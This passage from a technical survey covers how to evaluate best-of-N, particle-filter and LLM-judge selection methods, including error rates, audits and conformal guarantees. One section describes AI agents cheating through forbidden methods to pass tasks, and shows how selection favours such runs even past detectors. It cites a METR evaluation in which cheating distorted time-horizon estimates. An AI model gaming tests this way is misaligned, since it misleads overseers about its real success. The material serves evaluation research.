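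### Errors that a long record can hide

A judge may have to read hundreds of commands and results, and the decisive mistake may look like good practice. Kwok and colleagues describe two attempts to speed up a slow database query. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its result with the new query's result. The failing agent ran its check on a new database it had created, so it never showed that the two queries were equivalent on the real data. The judge noticed the difference but described it as minor. It gave both attempts the same score on a scale from 1 to 5 in 88 of 100 repetitions.

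Kwok and colleagues reduce such ties by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to them, instead of using only the most probable score. With this change and a finer scale, the judge scored the right attempt higher in 77 of the 100 repetitions. On Terminal-Bench, the best version of the judge picked the successful attempt over a failed one in 78% of pairs. Increasing the number of repetitions from one to sixteen raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%, as one would expect if the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

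Raghavendra and colleagues give the judge only the final edit, because earlier work found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a verifier. But the final edit doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule along the way. A sensible compromise is to judge correctness from the resulting files and tests, and have a separate scorer check the transcript for forbidden or careless actions. *AgentLens* (2026) addresses a related problem, the "lucky pass", in which a coding agent passes the tests despite a poor process.

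### Selection for improper success

Some runs score well by cheating, that is, by using methods the task forbids. Suppose that 2% of the base model's runs cheat and always get the highest score. Best-of-N then returns one of them with probability $1-0.98^N$, which is 10% for five runs, 26% for fifteen and 64% for fifty, even though the model's tendency to cheat hasn't changed. A particle filter can also favor cheating partway through a run if its value function has learned from rewards that count cheating as success.

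Even if improper runs score no higher than honest ones, they make up a larger share of apparent successes on harder tasks, as other false positives do. In the example, that share is 67% on a task where honest runs succeed only 1% of the time. Apparent successes on the hardest tasks therefore need the closest inspection.

Disqualifying the runs that a detector flags helps, but selection then favours the improper runs that the detector misses. If the detector catches 90% of the improper runs in the example, 0.2% of all runs are improper and undetected, and best-of-50 still returns one 9.5% of the time. Using fewer runs lowers the risk, and so does blocking improper routes in the sandbox before the runs start.

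A June 2026 evaluation shows how much the treatment of such runs can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half its attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

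| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, although they come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure. Discarding the runs with cheating is not a neutral alternative, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

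## Testing a population method and stating an error rate

Someone deciding whether to use a population method needs to know how much more often it is right than a simpler procedure that uses the same amount of compute, and how often the outputs it releases are wrong. A method can double a weak model's accuracy and still make too many errors to be usable.

### Labels and baselines

The correctness labels must come from a source that the selector never used, such as an answer key, hidden tests or an expert. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) describes a strict way to compare selectors. The researchers generate one fixed set of candidates for all the selectors, then delete answers and correctness flags from the files the selectors read. An automated check rejects any input that still contains an answer field. The researchers restore the labels only after a selector has chosen.

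A frozen set of candidates works for comparing votes, judges and reward models, but it cannot test a whole particle filter, because the filter influences which candidates exist. To test the filter, the evaluator has to run both it and the alternative in full on the same tasks.

The test tasks must also be ones that were not used to choose the settings. If a developer tries twenty settings on a test set and reports the best score, that score is inflated because it was selected partly for good luck, an effect called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies programs that repeatedly replace an instruction with a better-scoring one. Scoring only the first and last instructions on items not used in the selection gave an unbiased estimate of the gain. The estimate's typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points with 16 such items, about 6 with 64, and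 4 to 5 with 128.

Whether a population method passes a test can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems when the verifier is wrong at a known rate.

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single run | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Best-of-32, perfect verifier | 77.2% |
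| Best-of-32, 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Best-of-32, 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Best-of-32, 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |

When 30% of the verifier's verdicts are flipped, best-of-32 beats a single run, but a vote without a verifier does far better than both. A test of a particle filter should therefore compare it with a vote, best-of-N using the same scorer, and a single run of a stronger model, all with the same total compute, including scoring.

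"The same cost" depends on how models are priced. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared ways of dividing a budget between models, runs and verification. On a set of competitive programming tasks, always using the strongest model was the best policy if every model had the same price per token, but it fell 0.9 points short of the best if price rose in proportion to model size. On MATH problems with a simulated verifier, the smallest budget didn't cover one run of the strongest model, while three runs of a smaller one solved 36%. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, so the comparison has to use the user's own prices and budget.

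When a strong judge selects among a weak model's answers, the test should also have the judge answer the tasks by itself. According to *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a judge that beats the majority vote may be choosing well, or it may be solving the tasks better than the weak model did. In the second case, the user could have the judge answer directly instead of sampling many answers from the weak model.

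### Testing the scorer on the choice it has to make

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over many prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a correlation of 0.47 on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random selection. The judge picked the best answer 32% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

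Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. The judge and reference scores were both low for some prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among the answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, and two thirds of the pairs had tied scores. In a separate test, asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%, but that test included some deliberately bad answers, which made the choice easier.

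A judge that does well with pairs may do worse with larger groups. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate at finding the one sound record of an agent's work among four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring it against a single alternative. The test should therefore use as many candidates as the real system will.

### Results by task and by N

An average can hide losses on particular tasks. Suppose two procedures each attempt 500 tasks once, and the new one solves 15 more. If it solves 20 tasks that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one solved, the evidence for an improvement is strong. If the numbers are 40 and 25, it is much weaker. McNemar's test uses only these two numbers:

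$$\frac{(20-5)^2}{20+5}=9,\qquad \frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25}=3.5.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this test to tasks that an agent solves in every repetition. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for smaller changes, such as a rise from one success to two.

The evaluator should also plot accuracy against N, up to at least several times the intended N. If accuracy is still rising at the intended N, more runs may be worth the extra compute. If accuracy is falling at the intended N or just beyond it, the system is close to overoptimisation, and a small change in the tasks could push it past the point where more runs start to lower accuracy.

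A verifier can also hurt results when N is small and help when N is larger. When an agent had a single attempt at each software issue, rejecting edits that scored below a fixed cutoff lowered the share of issues it solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier discarded some correct edits and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planner used no verifier at N = 1, a lenient cutoff at N = 2 and a stricter one from N = 4.

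Extrapolating from small N is risky. In tests with a simulated verifier, a power law fitted to the first 32 runs mispredicted accuracy at larger N by an average of 7.6 points, because it predicted further gains after the verifier's errors had stopped accuracy from rising. Iyengar's formula was off by 1.9 points, but it was less accurate than the power law for top-score selection among agent runs.

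### One pass of a filter is one observation

A filter that ends with 32 particles has not produced 32 independent answers, because the particles may share an ancestor and its mistakes.

If the correctness of any two particles has correlation $\rho$, then N particles carry as much information about the average success rate as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 32 particles, this is 7.8 at $\rho=0.1$ and 1.9 at $\rho=0.5$. Nobody knows $\rho$ from a single pass, and the spread of answers within the population doesn't reveal it, since a collapsed population has no spread at all.

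Estimating a population method's error rate requires repeating the whole procedure from the prompt with new random numbers and recording whether each pass returned a correct answer. The main theorem of Golowich and colleagues likewise describes the distribution of the output over repeated passes, not the make-up of one final population. In best-of-N, generating 32 runs and choosing one answer also counts as a single result, right or wrong.

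Repeating the same tasks cannot replace testing more tasks. Suppose a procedure is right 70% of the time on average and about half of the variance comes from differences between tasks. One pass on each of 200 tasks gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Ten passes on each of those tasks lower it only to 2.4, whereas the same number of passes spread over 2,000 tasks lowers it to 1.0. When a test has several passes per task, the confidence interval should be computed by resampling whole tasks, as Landesberg does with prompts.

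Running a single task only a few times also leaves its success rate uncertain. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual standard error is zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, although neither result proves a true rate of 100% or 0%. After five successes in five attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

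### Success in any run and success in every run

If each run on a task succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1-0.2^5$, or 99.97%. This is called coverage, or pass@k. The chance that all five succeed, written pass^k, is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The two notations are easy to confuse.

For a user, reliability means success every time, because someone who acts on the results of five similar jobs needs all five to be right. Success in at least one of k runs is useful only if something, such as a proof checker, can identify the successful run. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three when success was required in all three runs instead of at least one.

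Testing a population method means repeating the complete procedure. On the task above, best-of-5 with a perfect verifier returns a correct answer 99.97% of the time, and five repetitions are all correct 99.8% of the time. A majority vote on a two-option question is correct 94% of the time, and five repetitions of the vote are all correct only 74% of the time.

Like coverage, the all-of-k rate cannot be calculated from a benchmark average, so the evaluator needs several passes per task. If a system always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, both rates are 80%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) used 20 trials on each of 507 business tasks and counted a trial as a success only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state. Raising a task's observed success rate to the power k overestimates the all-of-k rate on average. With 16 successes in 20 trials, $0.8^5$ is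 33%, but the unbiased estimate is 28%, the share of possible groups of five trials that contain no failure.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Human labels are expensive, so many evaluations report the share of outputs that a judge accepts. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct outputs, and let $t$ and $f$ again be the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong ones. The judge then accepts a share of $\theta t+(1-\theta)f$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

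$$\theta=\frac{\text{pass rate}-f}{t-f}.$$

With a pass rate of 80%, $t=95\%$ and $f=30\%$, this is $0.50/0.65$, so 77% of the outputs are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. This judge's uncorrected pass rate is too high for a system that is right less than 86% of the time and too low for a better one.

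The corrected figure needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in $t$ and $f$. If the judge grades 1,000 outputs, and $t$ and $f$ are estimated from 100 outputs that humans labeled correct and 100 that they labeled wrong, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from about 70% to 85%.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of correct outputs changes, provided the judge treats all correct outputs alike and all wrong outputs alike. Selection breaks this condition. Suppose 20% of the base model's wrong outputs contain a persuasive error that the judge always accepts, and the judge accepts 12.5% of the other wrong outputs, so it accepts 30% of wrong outputs overall ($f=30\%$). A selector that tends to miss the same error might raise the share of wrong outputs containing it to 60%. The judge would then accept 65% of the wrong outputs. At a pass rate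 of 80%, only 50% of the released outputs would be correct, while the correction using $f=30\%$ would give 77%.

The evaluator must therefore measure $t$ and $f$ on the selected outputs. If the program retried until the same judge accepted an output, and the evaluation reuses those verdicts, the pass rate is 100% whatever the true accuracy. Then $t$ and $f$ are also both 100%, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

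Borrowed error rates have misled evaluators even without selection. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with $t-f$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this difference, so a small difference magnifies any error in the rates.

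The problem also appears when a developer upgrades the base model. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of the 19 reward models Iyengar tested accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than from the 8-billion-parameter version. Resetting the cutoff for each model removed the difference. Unit tests have no cutoff to adjust. HumanEval's ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Even so, Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from stronger models were more often correct.

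If people have to label selected outputs anyway, they can often estimate accuracy without the correction. The next table compares three uses of 200 human labels when 77% of outputs are correct and the judge has the error rates from the first example.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Label 200 random released outputs and ignore the judge | ±6 points |
| Estimate $t$ and $f$ from 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, then correct 1,000 verdicts | ±7 points |
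| Label 200 random released outputs and adjust their average with 1,000 further verdicts | ±5 points |

A further drawback of the second method is that finding 100 wrong outputs would take about 430 labels. The third method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it if the judge accepts a larger or smaller share of the unlabelled outputs than of the labelled ones. If the judge is useless, the best adjustment is zero, which leaves the human average unchanged. This was the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, though it overestimated Gemma's lead on the biology questions, putting it at 14.9 points.

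### What an audit supports

The most direct way to estimate an error rate is to have people check a random sample of released outputs. If 1% of released outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors with probability $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. So if the checkers find no errors in 300 outputs, the error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. If they find one error, the upper limit rises to 1.6%. When they find none, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so claiming an error rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 outputs with no errors.

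The bound assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80% of errors and find none in 300 outputs, the bound rises to 1.25%. It also assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten passes on each of 30 tasks produce 300 outputs, but if the procedure tends to succeed or fail on a task every time, the bound is closer to the 9.5% for 30 outputs.

An audit covers only the kinds of tasks it sampled. Suppose 3% of a company's requests concern tax law. A random sample of 300 contains about nine of these, and even if all nine answers are free of errors, the error rate on tax questions could still be as high as 28%. If errors there are expensive, the auditors should draw a separate sample of tax questions. Changing the model, scorer, prompt or N requires a new audit, because any of these changes can affect which errors get through.

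Repeating audits until one shows no errors also weakens the claim. A system with a 1% error rate has a 4.9% chance of passing a single audit of 300 outputs, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such audits. A defensible statement gives the number of audits, the dates, the kinds of task, the sample size and the errors found.

### Conformal guarantees and abstention

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that return a set of answers instead of one and guarantee how often the set contains a right answer. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) adapted it to language models in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their program draws one output at a time. It discards outputs that have low estimated quality or closely resemble an earlier one, and adds the rest to the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or when it reaches the maximum number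 of runs.

These rules contain three thresholds, which the program sets using calibration tasks with known acceptable answers. Suppose the user tolerates a 10% failure rate, where a failure is a task for which the set contains no acceptable output. If one choice of thresholds fails on 20 of 300 calibration tasks, it seems safe, since a procedure with a true failure rate of 10% would fail on 20 or fewer only about 3% of the time. This is the same binomial calculation as in an audit. Because the program tests many choices, it also corrects for the chance that one of them passes by luck.

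With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration tasks, the resulting procedure returns a set containing an acceptable output on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of new tasks. This guarantee holds for any language model and any confidence score, though a poor score leads to larger sets.

The calibration tasks and the new ones must be independent draws from the same distribution. Standard conformal prediction needs only the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new tasks together would not change their joint probability. Both conditions fail if users start asking harder questions. Even when they hold, the guarantee applies only to the average failure rate across tasks. A procedure guaranteed to fail on at most 10% of tasks may still fail on every question of one rare type.

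Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 outputs per task and $\delta=0.05$. They repeated each experiment 100 times, and the average failure rate never exceeded the chosen limit. On the trivia questions, averaged over the range of limits, the sets were less than half as large when the method used the model's probabilities to decide when to stop as when it stopped after a fixed number of outputs. They judged whether X-ray reports and summaries were acceptable by automated comparison with a reference, so the guarantee for X-ray reports concerns agreement on 14 automatically extracted labels, not a radiologist's approval.

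The guarantee also requires only that the set contain at least one acceptable report. A set of six with one acceptable report meets it, but the user still has to find that report. Quach and colleagues add a second procedure that keeps only high-confidence sentences, calibrated so that on most tasks every sentence it keeps is correct. If the limit on errors is strict, the procedure may keep few sentences or none.

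Calibration cannot produce an answer that the model never writes. In the medical image tests by Zhang and colleagues, 16 candidates included a correct answer for 82.1% of the questions in one set and 61.5% in another. A conformal method limited to those candidates could not have guaranteed a failure rate below about 18% on the first set or 38% on the second. When no thresholds meet the user's limit, Quach and colleagues' method abstains altogether. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) instead uses calibration tasks to estimate the lowest failure rate achievable with a given number of runs, so the user learns which limits are realistic.

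Users who want a single answer can calibrate a cutoff in the same way and have the program decline to answer below it, though this leaves some tasks unanswered. Suppose the selected answer is right on 70% of tasks, and a cutoff lets through 60% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The program then answers 45% of tasks, 42% correctly and 3% wrongly, and abstains on the other 55%. Its error rate is 3% of all tasks but 6.7% of the answers it gives. A user who acts on every answer needs the rate among answers given, because a program can make the rate over all tasks arbitrarily small by answering less often.
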